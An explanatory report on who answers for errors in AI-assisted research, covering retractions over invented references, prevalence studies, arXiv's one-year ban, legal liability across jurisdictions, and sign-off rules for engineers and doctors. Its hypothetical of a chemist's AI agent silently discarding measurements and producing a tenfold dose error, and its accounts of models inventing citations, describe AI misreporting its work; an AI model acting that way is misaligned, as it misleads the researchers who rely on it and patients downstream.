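The process usually starts when a reader or someone on the journal's staff notices something odd and tells the editor, who asks the authors to explain. If the doubt concerns data or possible misconduct, the editor normally also asks the authors' university to investigate. The editor then publishes a correction if the findings still stand, an expression of concern if readers should know about an unresolved doubt, or a retraction if readers should not rely on the paper. A retracted paper normally stays online with a label. Authors and their institutions can also start a retraction, according to Wikipedia's *Retraction in academic publishing*.

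This process works better for invented references than for most other errors, because when a reader can't find a reference, the editor can search for it in a few minutes. To check a reader's suspicion that the chemist's agent discarded good measurements, the editor needs the chemist's files.

Journals seldom act on fabricated references. In *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz's team reported such references in 2,810 papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. According to 李 and 梅 (2026) in *谁的锅？*, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of those papers at that point, so they had acted on about 45. Many of the editors probably didn't know, because nobody had complained.

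Proposals also differ on which notice journals should use. Howard Bauchner of Boston University argued in the same issue that a journal should retract any paper with a fabricated reference. Topaz's team asked for a prompt correction or retraction where the false references affect the conclusions. Bauchner's rule is simpler and would frighten more authors into checking their references. But it would also require journals to retract a sound clinical trial because of one fabricated reference in its introduction, even though the patients took part so that doctors could use the results.

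### Why models invent references, and how software catches them

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from patterns in its training data. Unless it looks something up, it writes references the same way, with a surname that fits the topic, a likely journal and a plausible year. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this training favours plausible text over accurate text. Later training on human ratings can worsen this problem by penalising the answer "I don't know".

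*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten models. The models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't request references, so every invented citation followed a request. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models produced the same citation, presumably because real papers, unlike invented ones, recur across the models' training data.

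Search tools built for researchers prevent most invented references. They retrieve papers from a database and label each record, and the model then writes an answer using those labels. Ordinary code checks that every label in the answer matches a retrieved record. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, examined 100 references from two such tools and found that none were invented.

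Tay used a reference checker, the kind of program a journal might run on submissions. It looks up an identifier such as a DOI in a registry and compares the registered title, first author and year with those in the reference. If there is no identifier, it searches by title. The checker flagged seven of the 100 references as suspicious, but all seven were real works with missing identifiers or garbled details. Somebody therefore has to check each flag before an author is penalized. 李 and 梅 report that the *Science* journals already use automated checks and said in May that they had found no false references in their published papers, while the publisher PLOS was still exploring the idea.

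### How common invented references are

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest count of hallucinated references, an estimated 146,932 for 2025 across four collections, assuming that the trend up to August continued. Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the rise in the failure rate from its level before language models. If 1% of references had failed to match in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, for instance, they would attribute 0.4% of references to AI.

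Topaz's team tried to verify 97.1 million references with PubMed identifiers one at a time and found 4,046 fabricated references. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told Fortune that AI had not generated all of the fabricated references.

Tay cites two studies of conference papers. GhostCite examined 2.2 million citations in papers from leading AI and security venues and found that the share of papers with invalid or fabricated citations rose 80.9% in 2025. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from EMNLP 2025.

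| Study | Papers examined | Date of the figure | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,465,145 arXiv preprints | August 2025 | 0.39% of references |
| Zhao and colleagues | 261,928 bioRxiv preprints (biology) | August 2025 | 0.21% of references |
| Zhao and colleagues | 421,698 SSRN preprints (social science, law) | August 2025 | 1.91% of references |
| Zhao and colleagues | 374,807 journal papers in PubMed Central | August 2025 | 0.27% of references |
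| Topaz and colleagues | About 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central | Early 2026 | 0.36% of papers |
| GhostCite | 56,381 conference papers | 2020 to 2025 | 1.07% of papers (includes other invalid citations) |

The two figures for PubMed Central differ more than they appear to, because one is a share of references and the other a share of papers. In late 2025 Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate. The most likely explanation is that many invented references have no PubMed identifier, so a check limited to references with one misses them. Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some real sources as fabricated, if authors now cite more material that databases don't cover. The true rate probably lies between the two estimates.

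In most affected papers, only a small proportion of the references are invented. Zhao and colleagues found invented references more often in papers by small teams and by people with few earlier publications. An estimated 78.8% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators. In bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

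Fabricated references that go uncaught also make later checks harder. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. A checker that accepts such an entry as evidence will approve the same false reference in the next paper.

### Whether newer tools still invent them

The best models of late 2026 rarely invent citations. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote short literature reviews and invented 55% of the works it cited. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 seldom invented any, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou call the original finding "expired", meaning that no more than a fifth of the effect remains. Under that definition, up to 11% of citations could still be false,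 but Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the leading models as at or near zero.

Progress has not been steady for every model and subject. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts and found that GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. GPT-5.1 is an older model and court cases are not journal articles, but many researchers use free or outdated tools. Papers also take months to appear, so journals will keep publishing earlier models' mistakes for some time. The counts of published papers stop in early 2026 and can't show whether the rate has begun to fall.

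### Three retractions and who paid for them

In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain, nine months after publishing it. The two authors, from Ariel University and Tel Aviv University in Israel, had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references, a simple look-up that ordinary reference software does reliably. They didn't check the result, and most of the dozen or so references were untraceable, according to 李 and 梅, who draw on the retraction notice. The authors presumably started from real papers, so they may have been able to supply the right references afterwards, as the authors in the Norwegian case did for four of their six. *PNAS* retracted the commentary anyway. It also objected to an AI-generated figure, which broke its rules. Both authors lost the publication, regardless of which of them had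 used Copilot, and 李 and 梅 mention no further penalty.

*China Population and Development Studies*, a Springer Nature journal, retracted "Forty Years of Fertility Transition in Hong Kong" in December 2025, two months after publication, because some of its references were AI-generated and did not exist. The first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author, Paul Yip, was a professor there. Yip asked the journal to retract the paper and gave up his posts as associate dean and in research administration. The university said it would deal with the student under its disciplinary procedures.

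Here the employer divided the blame, which the retraction could not do because it applied to the whole paper. Yip's loss was public and immediate, but he remained a professor. A disciplinary record could do more damage to a student without an established career. It is hard to judge whether the division was fair without knowing who was supposed to check the references, though a supervisor who signs as corresponding author has at least accepted the job of reading them.

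In May 2026, the BMJ Group's *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper it had published in September 2025, which argued that biased algorithms worsen inequality in healthcare. Its only author was an American high-school student, who had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not verified the references before submitting. The retraction notice also cited evidence of "peer review manipulation", but the journal declined to give details. All the visible consequences fell on the student, whose name is now attached to a retraction. The journal has not publicly explained how the paper passed its review.

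People outside the author list also face some of the consequences. When *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article this year, its editor wrote to six scholars whom the article had falsely cited, to apologise and tell them about the retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), one of the scholars suspects that most such citations are never discovered. Researchers who relied on a retracted paper may also have to revise their own work.

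### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, doesn't peer-review papers, so it has to deter careless authors in other ways. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced on X that authors could lose the right to submit for a year. The trigger is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Dietterich's examples, which FlowingData reproduces, are hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as a note telling the author to replace illustrative data with real numbers.

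arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can also complain. If a moderator finds the evidence, the section's chair has to confirm it before the ban takes effect, and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web. Dietterich said that after the year was up, a peer-reviewed venue would have to accept any further paper before arXiv would post it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv will impose the peer-review condition only "in a number of cases", typically lifting it after three such papers.

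The ban can apply to everyone listed as an author on a paper, because under arXiv's code of conduct each of them "takes full responsibility for all its contents". Sigurðsson gave two exceptions. People listed without their consent are not responsible, and arXiv would generally report the offender to their institution. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv would leave the collaboration to identify and punish that person, though arXiv might also suspend them.

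A ban could still punish an innocent co-author. In the chemist's team of three, the colleague who prepared the samples could be barred from posting preprints for a year because the chemist pasted in a bad reference. Joint responsibility is easier to defend here than for an agent's statistics, since anyone on the team can look up a reference without understanding the analysis, and the threat of a ban gives them all a reason to do so. But all three would have to check sixty references each, or trust whoever said they had done it. A year's ban also does more harm to a doctoral student looking for a first job than to a professor. A fairer rule would let co-authors escape the ban by showing that they had agreed who would check the references and had reason to trust that person.

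Some scholars think a one-year ban is too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin replied that the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that sell fake or low-quality papers, and that legitimate authors can appeal (Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026)). Her first point is hard to reconcile with the finding that invented references are spread thinly across many papers. Most people who could face a ban are probably ordinary researchers, often inexperienced ones.

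Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule, because staff would have to judge each case and hear appeals. The likely number of cases supports his doubt. Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv papers gained 3,353 invented references in August 2025 alone. If each affected paper had two, arXiv would face more than 1,600 cases a month. Richardson added that if arXiv punishes only a few offenders, authors will have little reason to change. That may be too pessimistic, because checking references takes little effort, and even a small chance of a one-year ban might persuade people to do it.

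### What these penalties miss

Dietterich's reason for the ban is that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is convincing when a table still contains a note asking for the real numbers, but one false reference among sixty is weaker evidence that the rest is unreliable. In March a psychologist told Retraction Watch that she had supported every claim in a paper with published work over five years. She said that each AI-assisted revision had added invented sources, and that she had then submitted the wrong draft. If so, she may have been careful with the argument despite her carelessness with the references. Some evidence does support Dietterich, since by August 2025 the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. This suggests that invented references often accompany other faults.

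According to Zhao and colleagues, citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support is more common than inventing a reference and harder to detect. Suppose an author cites a trial in adults as proof that a drug works in children. The identifier is valid and the title matches, so a reference checker won't flag the citation. Tay describes newer programs that compare each claim with the full text of the cited paper, but none is foolproof.

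Better models could therefore make the ban less effective without making authors more careful. An author can also run a free reference checker, delete whatever it flags and submit the paper unread. AI-text detectors would not reliably catch such papers. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) found that detectors trained on a company's earlier models caught more than 99% of AI-rewritten abstracts just before one model change and 3.8% just after it.

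Editors should treat an invented reference as a reason to examine the rest of a paper, rather than as the whole offence. They could ask for the data and analysis code before deciding on a penalty. arXiv's moderators don't have time to do this, so they punish what they can prove from the text. This means an author can be banned for a year for leaving in a note about replacing the illustrative numbers, but would probably avoid the ban by deleting the note and keeping the numbers.

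## Legal liability when a published claim is wrong

A retraction or a ban does not compensate anyone hurt by a false claim. Suppose a chemist publishes a paper that is mostly the work of an AI agent. The paper gives the safe dose of a drug as 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but the data supported 0.5. A doctor follows the paper, and the patient's liver fails. The patient could sue the doctor, the chemist, the university, the publisher or the company that made the agent. Which of them would be liable varies between countries, and in the US between states.

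### The doctor and the author

The patient's best claim is probably against the doctor, who clearly owed them a duty of care. The main obstacle under malpractice law is showing that a competent doctor would have doubted the paper.

The patient would normally sue the chemist for negligence. They would have to prove that the chemist owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Carelessness may be the easiest part to prove, since a careful author would check a dose. A duty of care is harder to prove, because courts hesitate to make anyone liable to an unlimited number of strangers, such as an author's readers.

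Causation is also hard to prove. The chemist will argue that the doctor should have checked the dose, and that the patient's liver might have failed anyway. Suppose the drug damages the livers of 2 patients in 1,000 at the right dose and 3 in 1,000 at the wrong one. The error then caused the harm in only one of every three patients harmed at the wrong dose. If statistics are the only evidence, all three will lose, because none can show that the error was more likely than not the cause. In general, if the error multiplies the risk by *R*, the probability that it caused a given patient's injury is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which exceeds one half only when *R* is above 2. A tenfold overdose might well meet that threshold, but a small error that slightly raises the risk for thousands of people would not.

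US law also protects scientific debate. The leading case is *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. ONY and Chiesi made rival treatments for premature babies' lungs, and Chiesi paid for a study. The resulting article reported that babies who received ONY's product were 49.6% more likely to die than those who received Chiesi's. ONY sued for false advertising, among other claims, arguing that the authors had deliberately left out data on the length of hospital stays, which would have shown that the two groups differed from the start. The court assumed ONY's factual allegations were true and still dismissed the case. It treated conclusions about unsettled scientific questions as closer to opinion than fact, and thought scientists should settle those questions in journals.

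The ruling protects conclusions only if the data are not fraudulent, the authors describe their data and methods accurately, and scientists legitimately disagree about the subject. The chemist's paper probably fails the last condition, because scientists don't legitimately disagree about a misplaced decimal point. If the agent silently discarded measurements, the paper also misdescribes its methods, even if the chemist believed the description was accurate. The court reasoned that other scientists can assess a conclusion when they can see how the authors reached it, which they can't do if they don't know that measurements were discarded. AI-generated claims may therefore get less protection than ordinary ones.

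The ruling's scope is unclear. It concerned a competitor's lost sales, not an injured patient, and Tushnet (2013), in *Disputed scientific conclusions not actionable under Lanham Act*, wondered whether later courts would limit it to claims addressed to specialists. DMLP's *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* criticised the court for blurring the line between fact and opinion. An author who loses the ruling's protection is not automatically liable, because an injured patient must still establish a duty of care.

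### The university

An employer usually has to pay for negligence that its staff commit in the course of their work. The patient could therefore sue the university, which has more money than the chemist, but would still face the same difficulties in proving that the chemist was negligent.

The US government can seek money from a university under the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal funds can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In 2019 Duke University agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle a case under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million*. The government contended that a research technician had falsified or fabricated results from mouse experiments, and that Duke had used them in applications and progress reports for 30 grants. Duke could have owed up to $600 million,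 according to Times Higher Education's *Duke to pay $113 million in record research fraud case*. The settlement included no finding that Duke was liable.

Joseph Thomas, a former Duke employee, had brought the case on the government's behalf, as the Act allows, and received $33.75 million, or 30% of the settlement. Rewards this large give people, including outsiders, a strong reason to look for false data. In December 2025 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute agreed to pay $15 million in a case that began with Sholto David, an outside biologist who had found duplicated images in its papers.

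"Knowingly" in the False Claims Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. A university could therefore be liable if it had good reason to think an AI agent was inventing results and kept putting them in its grant reports, but it would not be liable for an honest mistake. The Act covers only federal money, and a patient injured because of the false results receives nothing from a settlement.

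### The publisher

Publishers are the best protected of the possible defendants. In the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited the book.

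The readers' two main arguments were strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the maker took every care. The court replied that a book's ideas are not a product, though its paper and print may be, and that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The negligence argument failed because publishers have no duty to investigate whether their books are accurate. The court also refused to make publishers print a warning. It cited similar rulings about a nursing student who tried a constipation remedy from a textbook and about Patricia Smith, who had read a diet book. According to the Pennsylvania Superior Court, Smith died in 1977 while following the book's liquid protein diet.

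The EU's highest court reached much the same result on strict liability in a case very similar to the chemist's. An Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, so none of the publisher, printer or author was strictly liable. The reader could still sue over fault under national law.

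A journal does more than Putnam did, because it sends papers to expert reviewers. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a publisher may take on responsibility for accuracy, and mentioned a magazine that was liable for a faulty product because it had examined the product and given it a seal of approval. The patient would probably fail if they argued that peer review is such a seal, since the court in the ONY case described peer review as vouching only for "some degree of basic scientific competence". A publisher that advertised a check of every dose would be more exposed to liability. Publishers therefore have a legal reason to promise little about accuracy, even as AI makes checking more valuable.

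GovTech's *Should you take advice from AI on how to forage for mushrooms?* describes AI-written foraging books for sale on Amazon, some of which suggest identifying mushrooms by smell and taste. A reader poisoned after following such advice may have no identifiable author to sue.

### The AI developer in US courts

The Ninth Circuit distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be similar. An agent that miscalculates a dose seems similar to a faulty compass, but a paragraph it writes about the dose seems closer to the mushroom guide.

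Two rulings on chatbots in May 2025 had different outcomes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed, to proceed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned that ChatGPT could be wrong. Neither case was about science, and neither ruling binds courts elsewhere.

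A lawsuit over medical advice is closer to the chemist's case. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California, alleging that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The suit also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

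Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Developers will find it harder to call a wrong dose unforeseeable, because they already tell users that their models make mistakes. But the patient never used the agent, and the developer would say that the chemist chose to publish the agent's output unchecked and that the doctor chose to rely on the paper.

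Congress may change the liability rules. In autumn 2026, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their main concern was cyberattacks, so a resulting law might do little for someone harmed by a scientific paper.

### The EU's new product liability rules

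The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, which settles a question still open in the US. Manufacturers of products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 must pay for the harm that a defect causes, regardless of fault. They cannot avoid this liability through their terms of service, and a warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe, so disclaimers should help AI companies less than they did in the Walters case. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can pursue its importer or authorised representative.

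The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The court then presumes the defect or link unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

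However, the directive says that information is not a product. It therefore matters a great deal where the error was.

| Source of the error | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Published paper giving a wrong dose or material strength | Not a product |
| Commercial AI system that gives a doctor a wrong dose | A product, but it is unclear whether a wrong answer is a defect |
| Commercial design file for a 3D-printed part that breaks | A product |
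| Free open-source software from a volunteer | Excluded |
| The same software built into a company's product | The company is liable |

For AI, the important unresolved question is whether a wrong answer counts as a product defect. A developer could cite the horseradish ruling and argue that a wrong answer is only bad information. But the court in that case treated the newspaper as merely carrying the advice, which was not one of the newspaper's own characteristics. A dosing program's whole function is to calculate doses, so a wrong dose looks like a defect in the program itself. A general chatbot falls somewhere between the newspaper and the dosing program.

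The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for their financial losses. A laboratory that spends a year and a grant following up a false result receives no compensation under the directive, although wasted work is probably the most common harm from false claims.

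AI systems already on the market stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Some member states are also late in changing their laws. The deadline is 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, but Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. A directive normally binds companies only through national law, so injured Austrians may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

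The European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people who sue over fault, for instance by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act regulates how companies build and sell AI systems, but it does not itself entitle an injured person to compensation.

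### What a lawyer's signature does

Courts have a simpler way to deal with unchecked AI output in the documents lawyers file. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments and factual claims have proper support, as far as the lawyer can tell after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A judge can fine a lawyer who made no such inquiry without having to find that anyone was harmed.

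The best-known AI case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them, largely because they had stood by the decisions after the other side said it couldn't find them.

The ICMJE's fourth criterion also binds scientific authors, but mostly to future action: they agree to help resolve questions that arise about their work, whereas Rule 11 covers what a lawyer did before signing. Science has no rule like Rule 11, partly because nobody is in a position to enforce one. A judge has power over every lawyer who appears in court, while a journal can do little more than reject or retract papers. Most papers also lack a reader who is paid to find mistakes, as a lawyer's opponent is.

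Funders could fill some of this gap by requiring grant recipients to make a reasonable inquiry and taking money back from those who signed without making one. Three features of Rule 11 would be worth copying. An opponent who wants a lawyer penalised must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the faulty filing, and a similar grace period would give authors a reason to correct mistakes quickly. A law firm normally shares its lawyers' penalty, and universities could be held responsible for their researchers in the same way. Judges also explain their decisions in public, so lawyers gradually learn how much checking is enough.

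Such a rule would not end careless use of AI. Courts have found invented citations in hundreds of filings since 2023, despite the fines. A reasonable inquiry can also take longer than looking up a reference. The chemist could have compared the recommended dose with the raw data and earlier studies in an hour or so, and would have caught the tenfold error. With that check, the chemist would probably still have missed a subtler mistake in the agent's statistics, and could then have signed the certificate honestly.

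## Human sign-off in medicine and engineering

Sign-off is a named person's formal approval, without which a document or decision does not take effect. A US lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. An engineer who seals a design certifies that they directed the work, which is a more demanding standard. Doctors sign prescriptions, and a pharmacist normally can't dispense the drug without that signature. AI can now do much of the work that engineers and doctors sign for, and researchers have tested how well people in such jobs catch a machine's mistakes.

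### What an engineer's seal certifies

In the US, state boards license engineers, and a licensed engineer must put a personal seal on the plans for most large structures. Engineers may normally seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers, quotes the society's definition of the term. Under that definition, the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, not just review the finished drawings, and must make the engineering decisions personally or direct the people who make them.

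Under the California Code of Regulations (title 16, section 404.1), an engineer who signs a document must be capable of answering other licensed engineers' questions about it. This is close to authorial warrant, except that a regulator can check whether the signer has it.

Some states also accept a thorough review as grounds for sealing a document. In Alabama, a seal may mean that the engineer reviewed another licensed professional's documents in enough depth to take responsibility for them, according to a survey of state rules by the law firm Baker Donelson. This rule would not cover a design by an AI system, which has no licence. Missouri's board once sought to discipline an engineer, Bruce Bird, who had reviewed, modified and sealed an architect's plans without supervising the architect's earlier work. According to Ott Law, nobody contended that the final plans were substandard.

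### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The best-known case about an engineer's seal also took place in Missouri. Two walkways at the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City hung one above the other from the atrium ceiling. In the original design, six long steel rods ran from the ceiling through both walkways, and each walkway rested on the rods separately. The steel fabricator found this hard to make and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the ceiling and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor walkway.

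The change doubled the load on the upper walkway's joints, which now carried the load of both walkways. In *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, Rechtien (2014) cites an estimate that the original design could carry only 60% of the load the building code required. With twice the load, the same joint would have had about 30% of the required strength.

Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change. The drawings carried the seal of Jack Gillum, the engineering firm's president. On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel was finished, the joints failed and 114 people died.

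The engineers who lost their licences had failings of their own beyond accepting somebody else's change, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). The original joints already violated the building code. Duncan assured an architect that the new arrangement was sound without doing the necessary calculations. When a technician at the firm asked about the change, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". After part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm extra to check the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection personally. The firm checked only the roof steel and reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

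The engineers argued that fabricators customarily design such joints. The court replied that Missouri law made the engineer who seals the plans responsible for the joints, regardless of who designed them. It upheld the revocation of both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate. Gillum was held responsible for Duncan's failures as well as his own, which included sealing a drawing without reviewing it or making sure anyone else had. The court added that the engineers would have deserved discipline even if the walkways had never fallen.

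The seal therefore made clear who was responsible, which is one of its purposes, and the engineers could not shift the blame to a chain of subcontractors. It did much less to catch the error. The firm certified the structure as safe despite having at least three chances to find the mistake: when it approved the change, when the technician asked about it, and when the owner paid for a check.

### Sealing a design that AI produced

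The NSPE opinion considers a hypothetical Engineer A who used AI to draft a report on groundwater contamination and a set of design plans. Engineer A checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review before sealing them. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations. The society's ethics board decided that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that sealing them without responsible charge was. It mostly approved of how Engineer A had checked the report, but objected to the missing citations and to Engineer A uploading the client's data without permission.

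These two verdicts are hard to reconcile with the society's own definition. If reviewing finished work never amounts to responsible charge, a careful review of an AI draft should not have been enough for the report either. Perhaps the difference is that Engineer A had watched the site for over a year and could judge every statement about it. The board compares AI to an engineering intern. An engineer gives the intern guidelines and constraints, then challenges the intern's recommendations. An engineer can do the same with an AI system that works in steps people can follow, but this is harder when the system produces a finished bridge design in two minutes.

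Licensing bodies mostly say the old rule still applies. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, to which the state boards belong, adopted a position statement in 2025 that makes licensed engineers responsible for decisions and tells them to check AI output independently. Idaho's board sent it to licensees in January under the title *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that it was not part of Idaho law. The equivalent body for architects also insists on "responsible control", but plans to reassess what the term should mean when they use AI, according to Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*.

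North Carolina's board goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which require the engineer to control all input data, keep records of inputs and outputs, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". An engineer who met this standard would almost certainly understand the design. But the standard rules out designs that only an AI system can produce, which may include some of the best ones. It also limits how much work one engineer can sign, because directing the work and keeping up with it take time.

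The NSPE board found that engineers have no general duty to tell clients they used AI, whereas most journals require authors to disclose it. The engineer is responsible for the plans whichever tool drew them, so disclosure adds less than it does in a journal. Even so, a client who knew that AI had drafted the plans might have checked the dimensions sooner.

### When a doctor follows or overrides AI

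US malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this standard to AI advice. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 5 milligrams and an AI system recommends 15 for a particular patient. A doctor who gives 15 and harms the patient is likely to be liable, while one who gives 5 is probably safe, even if the patient would have done better on 15. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. If using AI becomes part of the standard of care, doctors might instead have to justify ignoring its advice.

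Members of the public seem to judge doctors somewhat differently. In a study published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor had accepted or rejected AI advice and the patient came to harm. Accepting advice to give standard care protected the doctor, but rejecting advice to give unusual care gave no similar protection, even though the legal analysis suggests it should.

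Most of this assumes that a doctor makes the final decision, but Utah has begun to test prescription renewals without that step. The state can waive some of its rules for companies testing AI services, and since January 2026 it has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The patient answers questions online and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The system is not allowed to issue new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled drugs.

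Doctors had to authorise every renewal in the first phase, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in that phase after seven months. Accounts of the later phases differ. Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which doctors check 10% of cases and a third with random checks. Nonalgorithmic describes doctors reviewing the first 250 requests in each group of drugs before anything is sent and the next 1,000 afterwards, after which the system works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician. According to figures from the radio station KUER, cited by Nonalgorithmic, the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests by the end of September.

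Doctronic's early results look good but are hard to interpret. The first reviewing doctor approved 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. As described, the second doctor did not review renewals the first had already approved, so a second opinion could only raise the approval rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. High agreement could mean that the AI was nearly always right or that the doctors had stopped checking carefully.

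In the spring, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot and asked for its immediate suspension. "There is a reason prescription refills require physician authorization," the board wrote, warning that patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years without an assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That answers the board's concern about the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move on to refills that a doctor does not individually review.

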